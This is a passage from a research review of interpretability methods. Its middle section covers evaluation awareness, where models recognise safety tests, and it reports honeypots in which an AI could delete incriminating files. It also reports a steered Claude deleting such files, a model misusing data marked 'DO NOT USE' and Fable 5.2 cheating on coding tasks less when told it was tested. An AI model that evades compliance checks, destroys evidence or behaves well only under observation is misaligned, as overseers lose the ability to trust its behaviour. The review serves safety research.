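1. It labels each character, container and drink by its place in the order. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads there find the matching labels in the story and bring back "second drink".
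4. In later layers, it uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks, in which the model puts copies of the same label in two places and attention matches them to fetch what is stored beside the earlier copy. The small transformers that Arora and colleagues trained to look up values also stored each key next to its value.

To test step 4, the researchers used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the original, one layer at a time. After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the copied activations contained the answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer". The account predicts this answer, which is wrong for both stories, because the copied label would mean "first drink" and the first drink in the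 original story is beer.

In a test of the earlier steps, swapping the labels on the characters and containers changed the answer only when the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies of the labels changed together, so they still matched and the answer stayed the same.

Some stories also specify who can see whom, as in "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model then seems to use another lookback to attribute Carla's knowledge to Bob. When the researchers copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. They are less sure what information this lookback retrieves.

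This is strong evidence that the model has an orderly way to answer such questions, but the stories are easier than the Sally–Anne test because the model never has to attribute a false belief to anyone. Nobody refills a container, so the right answer is always either its true contents or "unknown". The prompt also spells out the rules, including that a character has beliefs only about what they did themselves or could observe. Without the sentences about who can see whom, the same lookups could answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", a question that isn't about belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also generalises to BigToM, an existing benchmark.

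### Keeping belief apart from reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) is mainly about false beliefs. A typical prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

The researchers searched the activations for small sets of directions that control these answers, and found two kinds. The first, which they call a slot, holds the colour but doesn't separate belief from reality. A slot found using questions about beliefs controlled answers about reality 87–95% as strongly as it did answers about beliefs.

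The second kind, which they call a router, selects whose colour the model reports. When asked simply to complete "The cup is", models usually give the real colour, red. The researchers copied the router's values from another prompt, in which someone believes a different object is, for example, green. The answer changed to "blue", Anna's belief about the cup, in every case in three model families. The other prompt's colour never appeared, as it would have if the copied values carried a colour.

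The model also uses the routers in ordinary runs, when nothing is copied into it. Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 7B lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality router lowered its accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

Each prompt mentions two colours in random order, so a model can't pass by repeating the only colour or the last one. In a test with nested beliefs, a 3B model got 94% right when the prompt mentioned one colour but only 28% when it mentioned two. The results also held with materials instead of colours and, in one model, with "reckons" or "is convinced" instead of "believes".

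In a separate set of prompts, the model had to infer a character's belief: "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben." Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases. The model used much the same slot for beliefs it inferred as for beliefs stated in the text.

Three 3B models failed this test and three 7B models passed it. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter came last. This gap between model sizes partly reflects the prompt, since a 3B model given four examples reached 87% regardless of the order. But the examples didn't help it distinguish a stated belief from reality.

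The prompts follow only a few templates. The router experiments use beliefs that the text states outright, so they don't show that the router works the same way when a model has to infer a false belief. In a companion paper, the same researchers report that false beliefs share a router with fiction, counterfactuals and other time periods. The mechanism may therefore be a general way of keeping different versions of the facts separate.

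### A mechanism in the model, a score on the benchmark

Trott and colleagues tested some of the same model families, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, and found at best 74.5% accuracy. The difference may be due to the stories, since Steele and colleagues' prompts specify who saw what, while a reader of the passages about John has to infer it from who was in the room. A model with a working slot and router could still fail if it doesn't infer what belongs in the slot. That would also fit the planner results, where scores rose once the model had a record of what each character had seen and heard.

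The case for a shortcut is stronger for Lu and colleagues' smallest models. Without training, 3B models had trouble with a single character who saw one of two painters. It seems unlikely that a few thousand examples taught a 0.5B model to simulate four nested minds. The 0.5B model's short responses are only weak further evidence of a shortcut, since Llama 3 70B also answers Prakash and colleagues' questions without writing out any reasoning.

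Apart from the BigToM result, the internal evidence comes from short stories that researchers wrote for these experiments. Prakash and colleagues explain that most existing benchmarks were too hard for the models and lacked the matched pairs that patching requires. So it is unclear how much of a typical benchmark score depends on these mechanisms.

Removing the belief router while a model takes a benchmark would help show whether its false-belief score depends on that router. Researchers would need questions where the character's belief is true and others where it is false, and they would need to check beforehand that the model answers both kinds correctly. If the model then answered that Sally would look in the box but still got the true-belief questions right, its false-belief score would depend on the router. If it still answered that she would look in the basket, the answer probably came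 from another mechanism, or another component had taken over the router's job.

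## Safety tests that a model recognises as tests

Some benchmarks are named after a disposition, such as honesty or harmlessness. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing company techniques with students. The model learns from company emails that a compliance scan could uncover the sharing, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. It passes if it leaves the files alone.

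Researchers call a tempting setup like this a honeypot. A model could pass because it wouldn't destroy evidence, or because it has detected that the scenario looks staged. Evaluation awareness means that a model detects it is being tested, whether or not it says so. If the good behaviour depends on this awareness, the model passes by an alternative route and might delete real files.

Evaluators are already suspicious of some scores for this reason. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that test recognition partly explained the model's low deception rates. Anthropic held back its full results for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it didn't trust the results to represent real situations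 because the model often stated that the scenarios were tests.

### Finding a direction and weakening it

A count of how often a model mentions a test doesn't show what it would have done otherwise. Researchers therefore try to weaken the recognition inside the model and run the same test again:

1. They write two prompts that differ in whether the situation is real, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."
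2. They record the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtract the second set from the first. This gives a direction, much like the one Hong and colleagues found between reasoning and memory.
3. They give the model a safety test and subtract a multiple of the direction from its activations at every token.
4. They count the bad actions and compare them with the count for the unaltered model.

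Researchers can also check whether a direction responds to tests they didn't use to find it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) takes the dot product of the direction and the activations at each token, then averages the results over the prompt. If the direction tracks tests, prompts from tests should get higher averages than prompts from real use.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

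The most detailed published results are in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the report released with the model. The researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Four came from pairs of prompts, and ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream".

| Test | Mentions a test, unaltered | Bad actions, unaltered | Bad actions, steered | Bad actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
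|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing only some of them led to bad actions. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by less, and the model took no bad actions in up to 1,000 runs. A rise to eight or nine bad actions in 100 runs is therefore very unlikely to result from an arbitrary disturbance. A rise to one or two is much weaker evidence that the specific direction matters.

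However, the random features aren't a matched control for the directions from prompt pairs, because Anthropic gave all the features the same strength, while the directions varied in strength. One of these directions produced the card's most striking example, in which the model stopped refusing and deleted the incriminating files. It did so without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such an action, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

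The research sabotage results suggest that test recognition isn't the main reason for the improvement over Claude Sonnet 4. If it were, suppressing recognition should have brought the rate of bad actions back towards 40%, but the rate was only a few per cent. This assumes that the steering removed most of the recognition, and a model that mentions tests less often may still detect them.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, from partway through training, was more sensitive to steering. Some directions raised its rate of bad actions on the honeypots above that of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic takes the difference between the two versions as a sign that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to test recognition. The difference could also exist because the steering worked better on the earlier version, where it almost eliminated mentions of tests.

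The researchers also used 50 longer scenarios in which another model plays the user over several turns. Suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those from suppressing random features. Mostly, the model followed harmful instructions more readily. In one scenario, it trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this violated the company's policy. It evidently understood the rule, so confusion is unlikely to explain what it did there.

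Steering can produce effects that play no part in normal behaviour, so Anthropic also examined 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activation of four of the features predicted which responses were bad only slightly better than chance. These features explain at most a small part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Later system cards

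Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, using automated audits, tests of deception and several other evaluations. The main result, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, was that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Steering made the model mention tests less often but had much less effect on unspoken recognition, so recognition could still matter more than these small changes in behaviour suggest.

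In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had seen "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a steering result.

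Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. They voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

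For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports a score based on the model's internal values. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

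*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because a judge can find a plausible link between recognition and a choice even if the model would have made the same choice anyway. The 43% therefore can't replace a comparison of bad actions with and without recognition.

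### Thirty-seven open models

Outside researchers can steer open models, which they can't do with Claude. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models had to judge whether chat transcripts came from tests or real use. The researchers scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real chat, so 0.5 is chance. Of the 37 models, 24 beat chance, and the best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

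Much of this ability to tell tests from real requests came from recognising the format. On a dataset that presented both tests and real requests in benchmark format and in casual format, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and the model called nearly everything in benchmark format a test. Larger models may depend less on format, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* describes a move towards context as models grow.

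Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. The measures included detection in chats, detection with format controlled, how well a probe could read the difference from activations, and how much the framing of harmful requests changed a model's response. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that detected tests better were less affected by framing (a correlation of −0.79). Detection in chats correlated at only −0.18 with detection when format was controlled.

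This is good evidence that the measures aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they're unrelated. With 32 to 36 models, a measured correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.2.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness has at least three weakly linked axes. Two are the internal signal and the model's stated judgement. They describe the third in one place as how easily rewording changes that judgement, and in another as sensitivity to the framing of harmful requests. The second description doesn't fit the claim that the axes are weakly linked, because framing sensitivity is the one measure strongly linked to detection.

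Rewriting test prompts to resemble real use might keep a model from recognising them as tests. The researchers recommend this, but most of the rewrites they publish make the prompts more like tests. One tells the model that it is being tested, and another that its reasoning will be evaluated. On a set of questions about whether the model is under oversight, such rewrites lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98.

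The researchers infer that the rewrites disrupt the model's answer but not its internal recognition of the test. But the rewrites add the same text to every prompt and keep the original differences between prompts, so the probe may be detecting differences in topic or wording that have little to do with recognising a test.

The study came closest to a deployment-style rewrite by telling models that a harmful request was part of a real situation. This lowered average compliance across 35 models from 18.0% to 12.2%, while telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%. If these models behaved well mainly because they recognised tests, they should have complied more when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader, but they complied slightly less.

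### Steering Llama the other way

Nayan and colleagues also steered some of the models. Steering at a single layer had almost no effect on how well three of them detected tests, but steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once had larger effects. The table shows the results of steering that model towards treating prompts as tests.

| Measure | Evaluation direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
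| Detecting tests in chats (AUROC) | −0.123 | +0.009 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |

Pushing Llama towards "real use" lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed its recognition of tests. You therefore can't assume that test recognition always makes a safety score too high. Perhaps Llama treats a test as permission to answer, while Claude treats it as a reason for caution.

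When the researchers steered Llama in the opposite direction, the gap between how often it called tests "tests" and how often it called real chats "tests" shrank by 6.0 points. A random direction shrank it by 5.3, so most of that loss in detection may come from general disturbance to the model. This is an exception to the researchers' statement that random directions reproduced none of the effects.

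The results of *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also suggest that recognition and its effects can change separately. In six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, a probe could detect evaluation awareness in the activations. In the OLMo models, where the researchers had versions from every stage of training, this signal was present before any chat training, grew during fine-tuning and then levelled off. The effects of steering, however, kept growing at every stage.

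### Which explanation fits?

If bad actions increase after steering, test recognition may have produced the good score, or steering may damage behaviour in general. If they don't increase, the model may recognise tests without acting differently because of it. These explanations predict different results in four experiments.

| Experiment | Recognition produced the score | Steering does general damage | Recognition has no effect |
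|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the evaluation direction | More bad actions | More bad actions | No change |
| Suppress random directions equally strongly | No change | More bad actions | No change |
| Give the steered model ordinary tasks | No change | Lower scores | No change |
| Tell the unsteered model that it is in a test | Fewer bad actions | No prediction | No change |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's honeypot results fit the first explanation best, at least for the features with a matched random control. Its financial-crime results fit the third, but the model rarely mentioned tests there, so there may have been little recognition to suppress. Nayan and colleagues also tested Llama on ordinary tasks. Steering lowered its GSM8K score from 84.8% to between 81.8% and 82.9%, so it did a little general damage.

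The fourth experiment doesn't require access to a model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding honeypot saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark, although it had cheated very little on most honeypots. These are quick, tentative results from very few tasks, but they are direct evidence that telling this model about a test can change its behaviour.

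None of the four experiments rules out that a direction encodes something besides test recognition. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its directions also encode ethics, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. This argument is weaker for a feature labelled "Lessons or tests from fate or God". Suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature may also make a model too trusting of everyone, including real users with bad intentions. Anthropic raised a similar possibility for Opus 4.6, where checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would make the same check in real use, and the original safety score would be more accurate than the steered one.

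To find out whether the direction does more than recognise tests, researchers could suppress it while the model handles requests that it takes to be real, and see whether bad actions increase there too. thezvi's post *Claude Sonnet 4.5* makes a related argument without steering. It argues that the model's behaviour also improved on some evaluations that the model couldn't know were tests, because they look just like situations it could meet in real use.

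Even if recognising a test does make a model behave well, the model is not necessarily deceiving anyone. Anthropic points out that noticing the test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The score would still be an unreliable guide to behaviour in real use, where that reminder would be missing.

As with planted shortcuts, researchers can check the steering method on a model they have trained to behave differently in tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several such models.

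## How far internal measurements can be trusted

Suppressing a direction inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the model to delete incriminating files, but Anthropic couldn't rule out that this happened because the steering had impaired its reasoning. Ablation, patching and sparse autoencoders all leave similar doubts. Researchers have documented several ways these methods mislead, most of which have a partial remedy. A harder test for any internal finding is whether it predicts which questions a model will get wrong once the questions change.

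### A benchmark for the methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores interpretability methods instead of language models. In one of its four tasks, a model supplies the missing name in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (the answer is Mary). The others are arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about colours that the prompt answers, and the science questions from ARC, which is the only widely used benchmark of the four.

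One part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits. The researchers keep the connections the method ranks highest, switch off the rest and measure faithfulness much as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. Here, each term in the ratio is the gap between the logits of two answers, one right for the question and one for an altered version of it. They repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The method's score is how far faithfulness is from 1 on average across that range, so a score of 0 means the circuit behaves like the whole model at every size. The table shows some scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

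| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Colours | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

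Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching, which takes much less computation than patching every component. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by calculating it in several steps. The information flow routes method looks for components whose output resembles the next component's input, without intervening on the model. It did worse than a random ranking on two of the five tests.

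The best circuit-finding methods are nearly perfect on names and arithmetic but not on ARC. So a method that finds a good circuit for a bare sum may not find an equally good one for real benchmark questions. In a later competition on the same benchmark, teams found better circuits by combining methods.

### Interventions that create their own effect

Setting activations to zero, or to their average, can put a model in a state that no real input produces. Later layers then receive values that never occurred in training, and the score may drop for that reason alone. *Benchmark Profiling* has this problem, and it also lacks evidence that its ablations were specific.

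The usual remedy is to copy in values from another real input. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching scored 0.28 when it used average values and 0.03 when it used values from a second prompt. However, Mueller and colleagues also used values from a second prompt to switch off connections when they scored the circuits, and they acknowledge that this gives an advantage to methods that do the same. The remedy is also incomplete, because the model produces each copied value on a real input but may not produce the resulting combination of values on any input. For example, if researchers copy "California" into one layer while the model processes a prompt about Dallas, other layers still represent Dallas.

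Backup components cause the opposite error by making a component look less important than it is. This may be one reason many of Qwen's answers survived Yan and colleagues' audit.

Measuring connections one at a time can miss backup components, even when each measurement is exact. On the name task, where lower scores are better, exact patching of single connections gave the best circuit for GPT-2 Small (0.02). On Qwen2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.49, worse than the quick estimate's 0.16. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. A method that considers many connections at once scored 0.03 on both models. Researchers who suspect a backup should therefore remove components in groups.

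### Waking a dormant path

Many experiments patch only one direction in the activations, to avoid copying everything else at a layer. Such a patch can change the answer through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 if the prompt is about France and −1 if it is about Italy, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but the answer would change if it moved. Researchers patch along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, using:

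patched = base + (v · source − v · base) v

With Italy as the base, (−1, 0), and France as the source, (1, 0), the term in brackets is √2. Multiplying it by v gives (1, 1), and adding that to the base gives a patched activation of (0, 1). The answer changes because b is now 1, although b was 0 in both original runs. The researchers could wrongly conclude that they have found where the model uses the country. Removing the direction wouldn't expose the mistake, because it turns (−1, 0) into (−½, ½), which also changes b.

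Makelov and colleagues, who studied this illusion, warn that a successful patch doesn't prove that researchers have found where a model stores a concept. The risk is greatest when a program searches for the direction with the strongest effect, because the search rewards dormant paths as much as active ones. Steele and colleagues found their belief router with such a search. Removing the router destroyed the models' accuracy on belief questions, but that alone can't rule out the illusion.

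Copying the whole activation is a useful check. In the example, this gives (1, 0), so b stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change. If patching a direction has an effect but patching the whole activation doesn't, the effect is suspicious. It may still be real, because other information in the whole activation may cancel it. Testing the direction on new kinds of prompt helps to distinguish a real effect from a misleading one.

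### Circuits that fit equally well

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, five circuit-finding methods each scored 0.02 or 0.03, but those scores don't show whether the methods found the same connections.

Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to use a particular circuit for the name task, so that they could check the methods against a known answer. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. Exact patching, which had given the best circuit for GPT-2 Small, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. The best method scored 0.81, although its circuit for GPT-2 Small was no more faithful than exact patching's. I wouldn't rank the methods on this result, because it comes from a different model with only one planted circuit.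 But it does show that a method can find a faithful circuit in one model and badly misidentify the true circuit in another.

The circuit also depends on the second prompt, so a claim about the circuit for a skill should include the prompts used to find it. For example, replacing a name with a random one tests the model's choice between those two names, not its ability to produce the right one.

The other part of MIB starts with a hypothesis about how the model solves a task and looks for the intermediate steps. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the one, as taught in school. The researchers run the model on "17 + 25 =" and replace the activations thought to hold the carry with those from "30 + 47 =", which has no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer, at the layer where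 each method worked best. The first two columns are for ARC Easy, where the hypothesis is that the model works out the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter.

| What the researchers copy | Option letter | Option position | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to give the predicted answers | 99% | 84% | 66% |
| Selected single dimensions | 100% | 82% | 64% |
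| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 94% | 67% | 60% |
| The whole activation | 100% | 72% | 46% |

The multiple-choice hypothesis fits well, but it concerns the format and doesn't explain how the model knows which option is right. The carry hypothesis fits much less well, as expected if Llama adds with the kind of overlapping heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. A partial match like this could tempt researchers to report that they had found the carry.

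### Features that depend on the dictionary

In every column of the table, sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary single dimensions, even though autoencoders need extra training and are meant to provide better units than the model's own.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many it is set to learn. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed the information they captured. Others mostly repeated information it already contained.

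Larger dictionaries also merge features. Training rewards an autoencoder for using fewer features at once, so a large one may learn "blue square" as a single feature instead of combining "blue" and "square". When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A different dictionary would therefore probably change Bohacek and colleagues' count of 314 concepts missing from all ten benchmarks.

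Results can also change when researchers train the same kind of autoencoder again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists features that change between training runs among the known failure modes. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one design three times each. On several standard quality measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs.

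Scores on two of the measures got worse during training, so an untrained autoencoder, whose features are random, would have looked better than a trained one. Chanin blames the measures, which seems right, so when an autoencoder fails to beat a random baseline, one has to check the measure before blaming the autoencoder.

A single feature can still be useful as evidence. Anthropic's steering results depend only on whether suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" changes behaviour more than suppressing random features equally strongly, even if the feature isn't a basic unit of Claude's thinking. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A claim about a benchmark would be more convincing if the result held across several sizes and training runs.

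### A vector that passes every check

An August 2026 experiment on function vectors shows how a finding can pass the standard checks and still be wrong. Function vectors are activations that carry a task from one prompt to another. For example, researchers can extract a vector for "add three months" from a prompt with the examples March → June and April → July, then inject it into a prompt that contains only "February". If the vector carries the task, the model should answer "May".

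The researchers extracted vectors from Llama 3.2 3B for shifts of 0 to 11 months, using examples drawn from different sets of months. They ran three common checks:

1. Can the model do the task when it sees the examples?
2. Do two separate halves of the prompts give nearly the same vector?
3. Does injecting the vector improve the answers?

The vectors passed, and even those from the most restricted set, September to December, raised accuracy from 8% to 26%. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that these vectors nearly always produced a month next to the one in the prompt, whatever the intended shift. The last column of the table gives the share of intended answers minus the share of neighbouring months, leaving out shifts of 0, 1 and 11.

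| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, worst shift | Intended minus neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The error didn't show in the average accuracy. Without a vector, the model repeats the month in the prompt, which is right for one shift in 12, or 8%. Vectors that worked only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would score 25%, almost exactly the "improvement" that the third check found.

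All four sets that produced the wrong vectors also did better on the first check than the two sets that produced the right ones, and their vectors were slightly more consistent between halves. Changing the layer or strength of the injection didn't help in any of 672 settings. The experiment covers one model and one family of tasks, and a second way of extracting vectors didn't work even with all 12 months, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

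Researchers can address this with little extra work by identifying the most likely rival task and scoring only the cases where the two tasks give different answers. The same approach could help show whether the neurons that Yan and colleagues amplified in Qwen recall answers or just promote the right token.

### Predicting wrong answers on changed questions

Most of these checks test what happens when researchers change the model, but what happens when the questions change matters more to someone who relies on a benchmark score.

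Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answer to a changed question is correct, mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. To answer, it should work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

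1. On ordinary questions, find the activations that hold one of these intermediate results.
2. Run the changed question, and copy its value for that result into several questions that the model has already answered correctly.
3. Check whether those answers change as they should if the model is using its usual method.
4. The more often they do, the more likely the answer to the changed question is to be correct.

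The researchers compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers. The table shows the AUROC, which here is the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. Where the confidence measure or the simulation had several versions, the table shows the best one.

| Questions | Confidence | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
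|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, ordinary | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| MMLU, ordinary | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe on the price task is a reason to be cautious about internal measurements. It did best on ordinary questions, but it was only slightly better than guessing after a change such as replacing the dollar sign with another currency's. Simulation was the best method on eight of the ten kinds of change, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

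This strongly supports tracing what a model uses instead of what one can read from it, but the method needs a correct account of the task in advance. For MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the researchers could use only the multiple-choice format, and the advantage was small. They also chose changes that had lowered the model's accuracy.

The method also requires running the model on the changed question. It can flag a doubtful answer, but a developer can't use it to predict from the benchmark alone that a new currency will cause mistakes. A large causal effect also doesn't guarantee that an activation will predict mistakes well. Huang and colleagues found early-layer activations that strongly affected the answers but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

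### Two ways to check brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, attempted the harder task of using only a model's activations on familiar inputs to predict how it would treat unfamiliar ones.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were valid. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a sequence is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get a perfect training score with either. The test sequences had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, such as "())(", which only the counting rule accepts.

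All the models reached at least 99% on familiar sequences, but they differed on the new ones. Most followed one of the two rules, while a few one-layer models checked only whether the first bracket was an opening one. They couldn't have been using this shortcut on familiar sequences, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, a model can contain a shortcut that has no detectable effect on its benchmark score but determines its answers on other data.

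To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other positions. They counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar sequences. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new sequences. A similar pattern predicted which of 79 other models would use sentence structure, not just word order, to turn English statements into questions.

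In the ablation tests, some types of head that predicted the nesting rule turned out to work against it. In the question models, ablation left the behaviour on new sentences unchanged. Removing a head had effects on familiar sequences that were only weakly correlated with its effects on new ones. A researcher who relied on ablation could therefore have dismissed the heads that best indicated how the model would behave.

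This result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that causally important activations were the best predictors, but the two studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted single answers from one model, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow by comparing it with many others. An attention pattern can indicate that a model has learned about nesting even if another part of the model decides the answer. However, discovering such an indicator requires many similar models, and nobody trains 270 copies of a commercial model.

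### Robust and brittle olympiad answers

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public competition to extend this kind of prediction to much stronger models. It is named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants receive a maths problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must decide whether the model's success is robust or brittle. Success counts as brittle if the model gets most of the changed versions wrong.

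The set has 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them new, with 150 for training and 30 hidden for the final test. Mathematicians turn each problem into a template with a short program that calculates the answer, so the organisers can generate as many versions as they need. In one geometry problem, for example, the three sides of a triangle become inputs. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Because the test cases come from only 30 problems, they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would.

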